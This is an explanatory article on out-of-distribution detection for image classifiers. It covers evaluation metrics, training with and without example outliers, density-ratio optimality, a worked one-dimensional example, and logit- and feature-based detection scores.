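# Training out-of-distribution detectors with and without example outliers

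## What the detector must do and what it may be shown in training

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples, then assigns one of them to every input, including inputs that belong to none. An out-of-distribution detector flags such inputs so that a person or a more conservative fallback can take over. The need is clearest where a wrong answer does harm. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe a driving system that meets a scene unlike any in its training data and ought to hand control to the driver. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, mention diagnostic models that misdiagnose diseases absent from their training data.

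The running example is a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Suppose it receives a photograph of a house number. None of the ten classes is correct, but the classifier has to return one, and it may well return "frog" with a probability of 80%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) measured a similar average in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, where they trained a network on CIFAR-10 and fed it house numbers from SVHN, another standard dataset. The top probability averaged 0.800 on the house numbers and 0.949 on CIFAR-10's own test photographs.

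Part of the cause lies in the last step of the computation. For each class *k* the network produces a raw number *f<sub>k</sub>*, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

With nine logits at 0 and the tenth at 3, the top probability is 69%. Raising the tenth to 5 increases it to 94%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) attributes much of the overconfidence to this fast growth; its classifier for handwritten digits gave random noise an average top probability of 91%. Hein and colleagues studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. They proved that, under a mild condition, multiplying almost any input by a large enough factor drives the top probability towards 1. The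 theorem does not apply directly to photographs, because pixel values have a ceiling, but it rules out any general guarantee that confidence falls with distance from the training data.

The gap between average top probabilities of 0.800 and 0.949 is still usable, and Hendrycks and Gimpel built the simplest detector on it. Any detector gives each input a single number, called a score, and flags the input as a likely outlier if the score is above a threshold. If the score is one minus the top probability, the average house number scores 0.200 and the average CIFAR-10 photograph scores 0.051. The threshold should separate in-distribution data, which come from the distribution the model learned to handle, from outliers, which come from any other distribution. The outliers that a detector receives in evaluation or in use are called test outliers.

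### Measuring a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure of an outlier detector. If one input in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore mostly report AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) and FPR95 (the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate) instead. Ten invented scores are enough to show how both are calculated.

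| Images | Scores, lowest first |
|---|---|
| Five CIFAR-10 photographs | 0.04, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 |
| Five house numbers | 0.02, 0.05, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |

AUROC is the probability that a random outlier scores as more outlying than a random in-distribution input. The table gives 25 pairs of one house number and one photograph. The house number at 0.02 outscores no photograph, the one at 0.05 outscores one, and the other three outscore all five. The detector therefore orders 16 of the 25 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 64%. An uninformative detector gets 50% and a perfect one 100%. Either group can be the "positive" class. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that swapping the classes only flips the sign of every score, so the same 16 pairs are still ordered correctly.

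FPR95 does not have this symmetry. It is the error rate on the negative class when the threshold is set so that the detector correctly identifies 95% of the positive class. Five images per group are too few for 95%, so the example here uses four out of five.

With outliers as positive, the detector must catch four of the five house numbers, so it has to flag every score of 0.05 or more. It then also flags four of the five photographs, a false positive rate of 80%. With in-distribution data as positive, it must accept four photographs, so it has to accept every score up to 0.20. It then also accepts two of the five house numbers, a false positive rate of 40%. The detector and the scores are the same in both cases, but the first rate measures false alarms when the detector catches nearly every outlier, while the second measures missed outliers when it raises few false alarms.

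Papers differ on whether outliers or in-distribution data count as the positive class. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats outliers as positive, while the *OpenOOD* benchmark (2022) treats in-distribution data as positive. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (Becktor, Schöller and colleagues, 2023) found that researchers cite one another's work but switch between the two conventions without saying so. FPR95 figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

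Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects how rare outliers are. If 100 of 10,000 images are outliers, a detector with an FPR95 of 10%, with outliers as the positive class, catches 95 outliers and raises 990 false alarms, so about one flag in eleven is correct. Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), because precision, the share of flags that are correct, depends on how common outliers are.

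### Which differences should count

A house number belongs to a class outside the ten, a change usually called semantic shift. A pencil sketch of a horse belongs to a known class whose appearance has changed, which is called covariate shift. Yang and colleagues describe both using a joint distribution *P(X, Y)* over inputs *X* and labels *Y*. Covariate shift alters *P(X)* but leaves the set of labels unchanged, while semantic shift alters both *P(Y)* and *P(X)*. Most work on detection targets only semantic shift, because a good classifier should still label the sketch a horse, and a detector that flagged it would interfere. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious operator may want the model to reject anything that deviates from its training data. The builder of a detector must decide which shifts it should flag before collecting outliers, because the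 same sketch could be a training outlier in one application and in-distribution data in another.

Outliers can also be near or far, depending on how closely they resemble the in-distribution data. For CIFAR-10, *OODD* (2025) takes its near outliers from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two collections of everyday objects and animals, and its far outliers from handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. CIFAR-100 has a "pickup truck" class, which is uncomfortably close to CIFAR-10's "truck". *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes in every near group a dataset from the same source as the in-distribution data to keep covariate shift low, so that incidental differences in how the images look give a detector little help.

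How closely the outliers resembled CIFAR-10 hardly mattered for the plain network of Hein and colleagues. The threshold that let through 95% of CIFAR-10 photographs also let through 78.3% of house numbers and 71.5% of CIFAR-100 photographs. They then trained a network to spread its probabilities evenly over the ten classes on noise images and on the most misleading variations of that noise they could find. The share of house numbers let through fell to 11.8%, but the share of CIFAR-100 photographs barely changed, at 71.1%.

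Recent detectors built on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions, show a similar gap between near and far outliers. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data, *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports an FPR95 of 37.26% on CIFAR-100 and 0.00% on handwritten digits. With CIFAR-100 as in-distribution data, *TINS* (2026) reports 33.44% on near outliers and 2.90% on far ones. The average FPR95 over mostly far outliers can therefore be low even when a detector misses about a third of the near ones.

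The boundary between near and far is partly a matter of convention. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, as near to the thousand-class ImageNet dataset, but *OODD* lists it as far.

### Where the detector's information comes from

CIFAR-10 contains no information about what else a camera will record. The builder has to supply it, either as a sample of the images the classifier receives in use or as an assumption about them. Suppose the classifier runs in a phone app where people upload photographs, including some of house numbers.

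| Source | Training data in the example | Sample of the test distribution? | What the builder assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution data alone | CIFAR-10 | No | Outliers get low confidence, or lie far from the training data by some other measure |
| Synthetic outliers | CIFAR-10 and artificial images or feature vectors | No | The artificial examples differ from CIFAR-10 in the ways that real outliers do |
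| Proxy outliers | CIFAR-10 and a large collection of other photographs | No | Cues that separate CIFAR-10 from the collection also separate it from the test outliers |
| Unlabelled deployment samples | CIFAR-10 and logged uploads | Yes, mixed with in-distribution data | Later uploads resemble the log, and training can cope with the mixture |
| Labelled deployment samples | CIFAR-10 and uploads that a person has sorted | Yes | Later uploads resemble the log |

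Whatever synthetic outliers add to the training data comes from the designer. Hein and colleagues made half of their noise images by shuffling the pixels of training photographs and half by drawing pixels at random, then blurred the results. They needed to assume only that such noise practically never looks like a real photograph from the ten classes. Another technique, which Becktor and colleagues build on, fits a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution to the network's internal feature vectors for each class and draws unlikely points from its edges. Lu and colleagues class this kind of synthesis among the methods that use only in-distribution data. That seems right in terms of the information used, since a generator fitted to images of trucks and frogs contains no information about house numbers.

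Proxy outliers are real data. For CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and colleagues used 80 Million Tiny Images, a large and varied collection of small pictures from the web. It adds information about what many things outside CIFAR-10 look like, but its mix of images differs from what the app's users will upload.

Only deployment samples come from the test distribution itself. Yang and colleagues point out that a deployed classifier produces unlabelled samples essentially for free, and that these samples match later inputs much better than data collected offline. However, the log also contains frogs and trucks, and the outliers aren't marked. Sorting the uploads by hand takes more work as outliers become rarer. If one upload in a hundred is an outlier, somebody has to look at about 10,000 uploads to find 100 outliers. Even a labelled log represents the test distribution only while users keep uploading the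 same sorts of picture.

Information about the test distribution can also reach a detector outside training. Lu and colleagues put "test-time" methods, which use incoming test inputs to improve a trained model, in a separate category. Developers who tune a detector's settings on the test outliers also use this information, though less openly.

### A short history, and what "outlier exposure" means

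Interest in the problem is older than deep learning. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces it to a 1969 definition of an outlier as an observation that deviates markedly from the rest of its sample. Engineers who monitored helicopter gearboxes or nuclear plants had plenty of normal readings but few or no failures, so they modelled only the normal readings. Moya and Hush named this approach one-class classification in 1996, and it overlaps heavily with the literature on novelty detection. Hendrycks and Gimpel's softmax baseline for classifiers with many classes, presented in 2017, gave the field a simple detector and a set of standard tests. Yang and colleagues date the term "out-of-distribution detection" to that year. In 2018 Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure, which adds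 a term to the training loss that usually pushes the model towards uncertain predictions on proxy outliers.

Despite the word "exposure" in the method's name, Hendrycks and colleagues (2018) did not train the model on the outliers they used to test it. They describe their auxiliary data as "entirely disjoint from test-time data" and treat the distribution of test outliers as unknown. They removed from 80 Million Tiny Images every picture that also appears in the CIFAR datasets, and they tested the CIFAR-10 network on house numbers, textures and other collections that it had not trained on. They also declined to compare their results directly with those of two earlier methods, because the developers of those methods had tuned them on samples of each test distribution. Nobody selected the training outliers to match the test, although a web collection of that size probably includes some street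 scenes much like those in a test set of places.

The term has since been used more loosely. Under the heading "Outlier Exposure", Yang and colleagues also discuss a method that trains on unlabelled deployment data, which exposes the model to the test distribution. Salehi and colleagues note that the 2018 idea is also called background modelling and closely resembles what others call semi-supervised anomaly detection. Readers therefore need to know where the training outliers came from to interpret a claim that exposure helps, or that a detector does without it. *OpenOOD v1.5* keeps training, validation and test outliers strictly disjoint in its benchmarks.

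## How the choice of outliers decides what the detector learns

The builder of a detector never knows the exact distribution of the test outliers. Working out the best score as if that distribution were known is still useful, because the formula has a separate term for the outliers. Families of detectors differ mainly in what their builders put in that term, deliberately or not.

### The best score for known outliers

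Let *p<sub>in</sub>(x)* be the density of in-distribution data at an input *x*, which measures how heavily such data concentrate around *x*, and let *p<sub>out</sub>(x)* be the same for outliers. If a share *w* of all inputs is in-distribution, Bayes' rule gives the probability that *x* is one of them:

$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{w\,p_{\text{in}}(x)}{w\,p_{\text{in}}(x)+(1-w)\,p_{\text{out}}(x)}=\frac{1}{1+\frac{1-w}{w}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{out}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)}}$$

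The last expression depends on *x* only through the density ratio *p<sub>out</sub>(x)/p<sub>in</sub>(x)*, and a higher ratio means a lower probability. Suppose outliers are four times as dense as in-distribution data at some *x*. If half of all inputs are outliers, the probability that *x* is in-distribution is 20%. If only one input in a hundred is an outlier, the probability is 96%. The proportion of outliers therefore matters for setting the threshold, but it doesn't change how inputs are ranked, and AUROC and FPR95 depend only on the ranking.

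Ranking inputs by the ratio of outlier density to in-distribution density is the best possible order. If we divide the space of possible inputs into small regions, flagging a region catches the outliers in it and raises a false alarm for every in-distribution input in it. To catch the most outliers within a fixed limit on false alarms, we would start with the regions that have the most outliers per false alarm, which are those with the highest density ratio. Neyman and Pearson proved the general result in 1933. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) applies it to outlier detection, showing that the ratio gives the highest detection rate at every false-alarm rate and is therefore the optimal score for both AUROC and FPR95.

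A network can learn this order without estimating either density. A binary classifier trained on in-distribution data and outliers with the usual cross-entropy loss reaches its lowest loss when its output equals *p(in|x)*. *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses this method to flag individual pixels, with proxy outliers in place of the unknown real ones. The ideal order stays the same even if the outlier sample is an unlabelled mixture that includes in-distribution data, because the mixture's density ratio is a constant plus a multiple of the true one.

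### What a detector assumes when it has no outliers

With CIFAR-10 alone, the builder has no *p<sub>out</sub>* to put in the ratio. The obvious substitute is a density score, which flags an input if *p<sub>in</sub>(x)* is low. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, showed that this score ranks inputs exactly as an ideal classifier would if its task were to separate in-distribution data from uniform noise. The proof is short. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, uniform noise has a density of 1 everywhere, so the ideal classifier's output is

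$$p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{in}}(x)}{p_{\text{in}}(x)+\lambda}$$

where λ is the number of noise images per in-distribution image in training. Whatever the value of λ, the fraction rises whenever *p<sub>in</sub>(x)* rises. Leaving the outliers out of the formula has the same effect as assuming that they spread evenly over every possible input.

This assumption is strange for photographs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at 32 × 32 pixels. If all of them are random, the image looks like television static, which people don't upload to photo apps. Bitterwolf and colleagues argue that a classifier that can tell a few kinds of photograph from noise has learned little about photographs of other things, and they give this as a reason why density scores often perform poorly on real images.

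*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (Zhang and Wischik, 2022) traces the idea of a constant outlier density to a 1994 paper by Christopher Bishop. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that the density score has the best possible AUROC if the outliers are uniform. The density score is also optimal for non-uniform outliers, as long as the density ratio rises as *p<sub>in</sub>* falls. For instance, if the in-distribution data follow a bell curve, outliers from a wider bell curve with the same centre meet this condition. Roughly speaking, a builder who uses the density score assumes that outliers are more spread out than in-distribution data.

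Several widely used detectors make the same assumption. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* (2020) lists two classic examples, kernel density estimation and the one-class support vector machine. *FLatS* (Lin and Gu, 2023) adds two scores that use a network's internal feature vectors. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features lie from the nearest class average, and the nearest-neighbour score measures their distance to the *k*-th closest training example. Both scores roughly measure how sparse the in-distribution data are around the input, without accounting for how common outliers are there.

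Lin and Gu tested a correction on text. They took an input's distance to the training data and subtracted half of its distance to its neighbours in English Wikipedia, so that sentences resembling Wikipedia count as more outlying. On CLINC150, a set of user requests sorted by intent, this lowered FPR95 from 13.50% to 9.90% without retraining the classifier. This modest gain came entirely from replacing the constant outlier density with a rough estimate of a real one.

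Detectors that use the classifier's confidence also have an implied outlier distribution. Zhang and Wischik consider one that flags an input if the entropy *H(x)* of its class probabilities is high. Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities spread over the classes: it is 0 if one class has all the probability and about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10, if ten classes share it equally. Such a detector would be optimal if

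$$p_{\text{out}}(x)\propto e^{H(x)}\,p_{\text{in}}(x)$$

For the CIFAR-10 classifier, the implied outliers are reweighted CIFAR-10 photographs, with the most ambiguous getting up to ten times the weight of the clearest. House numbers appear in this distribution only if they appear in CIFAR-10. Zhang and Wischik give a similar interpretation of a score that adds an image's compressed size to its log density. Using that score means assuming that simple, easily compressed images are common among outliers.

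This way of reading scores cannot reveal what a builder had in mind, because the same algebra works for almost any score and many different outlier distributions lead to the same order. It can identify outliers for which a given detector would be hard to beat, and the builder can then compare them with the inputs that the application is likely to receive.

### A one-dimensional example

The effect of training outliers is visible even when each input is a single number. Suppose the in-distribution data follow N(0, 1), the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The test outliers are either narrow or shifted. Narrow outliers follow N(0, 0.2²), so they fall where in-distribution data are densest. Shifted outliers follow N(4, 1) and mostly lie to the right of the in-distribution data.

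Zhang and Wischik use nearly the same example of narrow outliers to explain a well-known failure on real images, in which a density model trained on CIFAR-10 gave house numbers higher densities than CIFAR-10's own photographs. The researchers who reported the failure suggested that house numbers "sit inside" the distribution of CIFAR-10, with about the same mean and a smaller variance.

Let *Z* and *Z′* be independent draws from N(0, 1). Then *Z* is an in-distribution input, 0.2*Z′* is a narrow outlier and 4 + *Z′* is a shifted outlier. Let Φ(*t*) be the probability that *Z* is less than *t*. AUROC is the probability that the outlier scores higher than the in-distribution input.

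**Density score.** The density of N(0, 1) falls as *x* moves away from 0 in either direction, so the detector ranks inputs by |*x*|. A narrow outlier wins if |0.2*Z′*| > |*Z*|, that is, if |*Z*/*Z′*| < 0.2. The ratio of two independent standard normal draws follows the Cauchy distribution, for which

$$P\!\left(\left|\frac{Z}{Z'}\right|<0.2\right)=\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(0.2)=12.6\%$$

A shifted outlier wins if |4 + *Z′*| > |*Z*|. Squaring both sides and factoring turns this into (4 + *Z′* − *Z*)(4 + *Z′* + *Z*) > 0. The two factors are independent, and each is normal with mean 4 and variance 2. Their product is positive if both are positive or both are negative:

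$$\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\right)^2+\left(1-\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{4}{\sqrt2}\right)\right)^2=0.9977^2+0.0023^2=99.5\%$$

**Trained on shifted outliers.** The density ratio is

$$\frac{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}}{e^{-x^2/2}}=e^{4x-8}$$

which grows with *x*, so the detector ranks inputs by *x* itself. A narrow outlier wins if 0.2*Z′* > *Z*. The difference 0.2*Z′* − *Z* is symmetric around 0, so this happens 50% of the time. A shifted outlier wins if 4 + *Z′* > *Z*, which has a probability of Φ(4/√2) = 99.8%.

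**Trained on narrow outliers.** The density ratio is

$$\frac{\frac{1}{0.2}\,e^{-x^2/(2\cdot 0.04)}}{e^{-x^2/2}}=5\,e^{-12x^2}$$

which is highest at 0 and falls as |*x*| grows. The order is the exact reverse of the density score's, so each AUROC is 100% minus the earlier figure: 87.4% on narrow outliers and 0.5% on shifted ones.

| Detector | Ranks inputs by | AUROC, narrow outliers | AUROC, shifted outliers |
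|---|---|---|---|
| Density score, no outliers | distance from 0 | 12.6% | 99.5% |
| Trained on shifted outliers | *x* | 50.0% | 99.8% |
| Trained on narrow outliers | closeness to 0 | 87.4% | 0.5% |

Training on matching outliers gives the best result in each column, but how much it helps depends on how wrong the default assumption was. On shifted outliers, the density score is already nearly perfect, and matching samples add only 0.3 percentage points. On narrow outliers, they add about 75 points, reaching 87.4%. More training data or a larger network could not improve on that figure, because narrow outliers overlap too much with ordinary data.

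Training on mismatched outliers can be worse than training on none. A detector trained on narrow outliers is almost always wrong about shifted ones, which the density score would have caught. A more ordinary mismatch can cause the same failure. Suppose the builder trains a detector on outliers from N(4, 1), but the outliers it meets in use come from N(−4, 1). The detector still ranks inputs by *x*, so large negative numbers get the lowest outlier scores, and its AUROC is 0.2%. The density score has an AUROC of 99.5% for either set of outliers.

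Training on a variety of outliers gives some protection. If half of the training outliers are narrow and half are shifted, the density ratio is high both near 0 and far to the right. Numerical integration gives an AUROC of about 86% on narrow outliers and 98% on shifted ones, both within two points of the best possible. The mixture still doesn't help detect outliers from N(−4, 1), which neither half covers.

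The example also shows that what counts as "uniform" is arbitrary. Järve and colleagues point out that density depends on the units or feature space used to measure it, so even a simple rescaling can move a point from a dense region to a sparse one. Suppose the instrument in this example records *e<sup>x</sup>* instead of *x*. No information is lost, but the density of the recorded number peaks where *x* = −1, so a density score now ranks inputs by their distance from −1. Its AUROC on narrow outliers rises from 12.6% to 47.5%. The density ratio is unaffected, because the change of units multiplies *p<sub>in</sub>* and *p<sub>out</sub>* by the same factor. Computing densities on a network's feature vectors instead of on pixels therefore also changes the assumption about outliers.

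### What training with labels adds

The example ignored the labels, but a CIFAR-10 classifier also has to name the object. Bitterwolf and colleagues asked what score results if a network learns both tasks perfectly. The answer depends only on two quantities. The first, *q* = *p(in|x)*, is the probability that *x* is in-distribution, given the outliers used in training. The second, *m*, is the largest class probability *p(k|x, in)* that an ideal classifier would give if *x* were in-distribution. The scores below are high for ordinary inputs, so a detector flags inputs with low scores.

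The most direct method adds a background class, which for CIFAR-10 is an eleventh class that contains all the training outliers. An ideal classifier returns the true probabilities. The background class gets 1 − *q*, and each ordinary class *k* gets *q* · *p(k|x, in)*. The builder can then use either the probability that the input is not background or the top probability among the ordinary classes:

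$$s_1(x)=1-p(\text{background}\mid x)=q,\qquad s_2(x)=\max_k\,p(k\mid x)=q\,m$$

Outlier exposure keeps the original *K* classes and trains the network to give each of them a probability of 1/*K* on proxy outliers. Consider everything the training process asks for at a single input *x*. A share *q* of the examples there is in-distribution, with labels in the proportions *p(k|x, in)*. The remaining share 1 − *q* consists of outliers, whose target is 1/*K* for every class. If the network's probabilities are *p<sub>k</sub>(x)*, the expected loss is

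$$-\sum_{k}\left[q\,p(k\mid x,\text{in})+\frac{1-q}{K}\right]\log p_k(x)$$

The terms in brackets add up to 1, and a cross-entropy loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the targets. Each *p<sub>k</sub>(x)* therefore equals the term in its bracket, and the top probability, which serves as the score, is

$$s_3(x)=q\,m+\frac{1-q}{K}=\frac1K+q\left(m-\frac1K\right)$$

Changing the weight on the outlier term in the loss has the same effect as changing the proportion of outliers in the training data.

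Energy training looks quite different. The energy of an input is *E* = −log Σ<sub>k</sub> *e*<sup>*f<sub>k</sub>*</sup>, where *f<sub>k</sub>* are the logits, and it is low if at least one logit is high. The training loss contains the usual classification term, a squared penalty on in-distribution energies above a margin *a*, and a squared penalty on outlier energies below a higher margin *b*. Adding the same number to every logit changes the energy but leaves the softmax probabilities as they were, so an ideal network can satisfy the classification term and the energy penalties separately. At a given *x*, the two penalties add up to

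$$q\,(E-a)^2+(1-q)\,(b-E)^2$$

for energies between the margins, and the minimum is at *E* = *qa* + (1 − *q*)*b*. As *q* rises from 0 to 1, the best energy falls steadily from *b* to *a*. Ranking inputs by negative energy is therefore the same as ranking them by *s<sub>1</sub>*.

Four invented inputs show how the scores differ for ten classes.

| Input | *q* | *m* | *s<sub>1</sub>* | *s<sub>2</sub>* | *s<sub>3</sub>* |
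|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear CIFAR-10 photograph of a horse | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Blurred CIFAR-10 photograph of an animal | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Training outlier that resembles a truck | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| House number, unlike any training outlier | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The house number shows why it helps to include the classifier's confidence, *m*, in the score. The house number resembles none of the training outliers, so *q* is high, and a detector that uses *s<sub>1</sub>* accepts it with nearly the same score as the horse. But *m* depends only on the labelled in-distribution data. If the classifier has low confidence on the house number, *s<sub>2</sub>* and *s<sub>3</sub>* drop well below the horse's score even though the training outliers did not help. An input needs both a high *q* and a high *m* to get a high *s<sub>2</sub>*,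 which makes *s<sub>2</sub>* less sensitive to the choice of training outliers.

If the test outliers come from the same distribution as the training outliers, *q* gives the best possible order, so multiplying it by *m* cannot improve that order and may make it worse. Here *s<sub>1</sub>* correctly separates the blurred animal from the truck-like outlier, with scores of 0.90 and 0.20. With *s<sub>2</sub>* the gap almost disappears, and *s<sub>3</sub>* ranks the blurred animal as the more outlying of the two. Working backwards, as Zhang and Wischik did with entropy, shows that *s<sub>2</sub>* would be optimal if the test outliers were distributed like the entire training mixture, in-distribution data included, but with more weight on inputs that the classifier finds ambiguous.

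Whether flagging the blurred animal is a mistake depends on the purpose of the flag. The classifier would probably mislabel the picture, so the builder of the photo app may want it reviewed. Paplhám and colleagues treat catching likely errors as a separate task from detecting outliers, and the best score for it is the expected loss of the prediction. In a one-dimensional example where they could compute every optimal score exactly, they used each score to reject a fifth of the inputs. At most 1% of the inputs rejected as likely errors or as outliers were rejected as both.

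Bitterwolf and colleagues found a case in which *s<sub>2</sub>* separates inliers from outliers perfectly and the similar score *s<sub>3</sub>* does not. A classifier has to name the country that issued a one-euro coin. One side of the coin is specific to the country, and the other is the same everywhere. Half of the training photographs show each side, and the training outliers are poker chips. For the common side, the best possible prediction gives each of the *K* countries a probability of 1/*K*. Outlier exposure trains the classifier to give the same prediction for a poker chip. The score *s<sub>3</sub>* is then 1/*K* for both the common side and the chips, because *m* − 1/*K* is zero and *q* drops out of the formula. Half of the coins tie with the chips and the other half score higher, so AUROC is 75%. With a background class, *s<sub>1</sub>* is 1 for coins and 0 for chips, and *s<sub>2</sub>*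 is at least 1/*K* for coins and 0 for chips, so both scores separate them perfectly.

On this basis, Bitterwolf and colleagues recommend *s<sub>2</sub>* as the safest choice if the test outliers are unknown, though they leave open whether it has a comparable blind spot. Their results with mismatched outliers are more mixed than the formulas suggest. When they trained a CIFAR-10 network with house numbers as its background class, *s<sub>2</sub>* had a better average AUROC on other outliers than *s<sub>1</sub>* (89.6% against 83.6%) but a worse average FPR95 (63.0% against 54.3%).

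### Ideal scores and real networks

These equivalences hold at the optimum, which a network reaches only with unlimited data, enough flexibility and perfect training. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that convergence can be arbitrarily slow and that each method has its own biases. In theory, a density model and a classifier trained against uniform noise rank inputs identically. But in their tests with CIFAR-10, one density model had an AUROC of 21% on images of house numbers, while the noise classifier reached 71%.

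Random pixels practically never form anything like a photograph, so training against noise barely constrains how the network scores photographs outside CIFAR-10. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* similarly argues that a classifier would need an enormous number of noise samples to fill a high-dimensional space. The network's behavior between those samples depends on its architecture and the features it happened to learn.

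Real proxy outliers also leave parts of the input space uncovered. If an image of a house number has essentially zero density under both CIFAR-10 and the training outliers, the density ratio is zero divided by zero, and the theory doesn't determine how the detector will score the image. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest choosing training outliers whose distribution covers the whole input space, so that the ratio is defined everywhere, but a finite sample still leaves most of that space empty.

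These gaps can help the builder. The detector in the one-dimensional example took a single number as input, and the direction it learned from N(4, 1) was useless for N(−4, 1). An image network learns thousands of features, and some that separate CIFAR-10 from a broad collection of web pictures may also respond to pictures of house numbers, which were absent from the collection. *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection* reports that a plain classifier, despite its inefficiency against random noise, can work well on images when its example anomalies are natural photographs.

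## Training on in-distribution data alone

Most detectors that use only in-distribution data rely on post-hoc scores, which turn a trained classifier's outputs into one number without changing its weights or accuracy. Someone with only CIFAR-10 and a trained classifier can have a working detector within hours. Lu and colleagues distinguish these scores from methods that change the training itself, but neither approach requires collecting outliers.

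Setting the threshold also requires only in-distribution data. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual practice of setting it so that 95% of held-out in-distribution inputs pass. The false-alarm rate is then about 5%, as long as later in-distribution data look the same. The builder has no estimate of how many outliers the detector will miss, because that depends on whether the assumption behind the score fits those outliers.

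### Scores computed from the logits

The softmax score, one minus the top probability, relies on outliers looking ambiguous. The energy score, −log Σ<sub>k</sub> *e*<sup>*f<sub>k</sub>*</sup>, also depends on the overall level of the logits. Suppose a classifier with three classes returns the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The top probability is 54.6/58.3 = 93.6%, so the softmax score is 0.064, and the energy is −log 58.3 = −4.07. Lowering every logit by 3, to (1, −2, −3), leaves the softmax score at 0.064 but raises the energy to −1.07, which is more outlying. The energy score relies on outliers providing weak evidence for every class, even if the evidence favours one of them.

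Ordinary training does little to separate in-distribution inputs from outliers by the overall level of their logits. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probabilities, which don't change when every logit shifts by the same amount, so any useful difference in level is a by-product. The gain from switching to the energy score therefore varies. On one of the CIFAR benchmarks in *Local Background Features Matter in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the switch lowered the average FPR95 over six outlier datasets from 40.95% to 26.69%. Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, tried it on a classifier of apple-leaf diseases and found almost no change. AUROC went from 48.2% to 51.6% on cars, from 77.5% to 77.7% on textures, and from 41.5% to 40.4% on flowers, which means that both scores usually ranked a flower as more ordinary than an apple leaf.

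A newer score, LogitGap, compares the largest logit with the remaining ones. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an FPR95 2.26% lower than the softmax score's. LogitGap uses only the gaps between logits, so it too gives both logit vectors in the example the same score.

### Why ReLU networks can be confident far from their data

The result of Hein and colleagues, that scaling up almost any input makes a ReLU network confident, has a geometric explanation. A ReLU network splits the input space into a finite number of regions and computes a fixed linear function, plus a constant, in each. If we multiply an input *x* by a growing factor α, the path eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, every logit is a straight line in α:

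$$f_k(\alpha x)=a_k\,\alpha+b_k$$

If one class has the steepest slope *a<sub>k</sub>*, its lead over the others grows in proportion to α. With two classes, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 and no constant terms, the top probability is 88% at α = 10 and 99.995% at α = 50. The energy score has the same problem. If the steepest slope is positive, the energy falls without limit as α grows, so the input looks more and more ordinary.

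Distances between feature vectors work better here. The features also change linearly along the path, so unless they stop changing, they end up far from the features of any training example. However, several distance scores first scale each feature vector to length 1, which removes this protection because the vector's direction converges as α grows.

### Distances in feature space

Let *z* be the feature vector that the network computes just before the logits. The Mahalanobis score uses the mean μ<sub>c</sub> of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around their class means:

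$$d(x)=\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance matrix measures displacement in each direction relative to the usual spread in that direction. If the features have a variance of 4 in one direction and 0.25 in another, a displacement of 2 adds 2²/4 = 1 to the distance in the first direction and 2²/0.25 = 16 in the second. The score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance, and that outliers differ from the classes in directions where in-distribution data vary little.

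Real features often violate the Gaussian assumption. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein trace the score's uneven performance across models to large differences in feature vector length. Scaling every vector to length 1 before computing the means and covariance largely solves this problem.

The nearest-neighbour score does without the clouds. It usually scales the vectors to length 1 and measures the distance from the input to the *k*-th closest training example:

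$$d_k(x)=\left\lVert \frac{z}{\lVert z\rVert}-z_{(k)}\right\rVert$$

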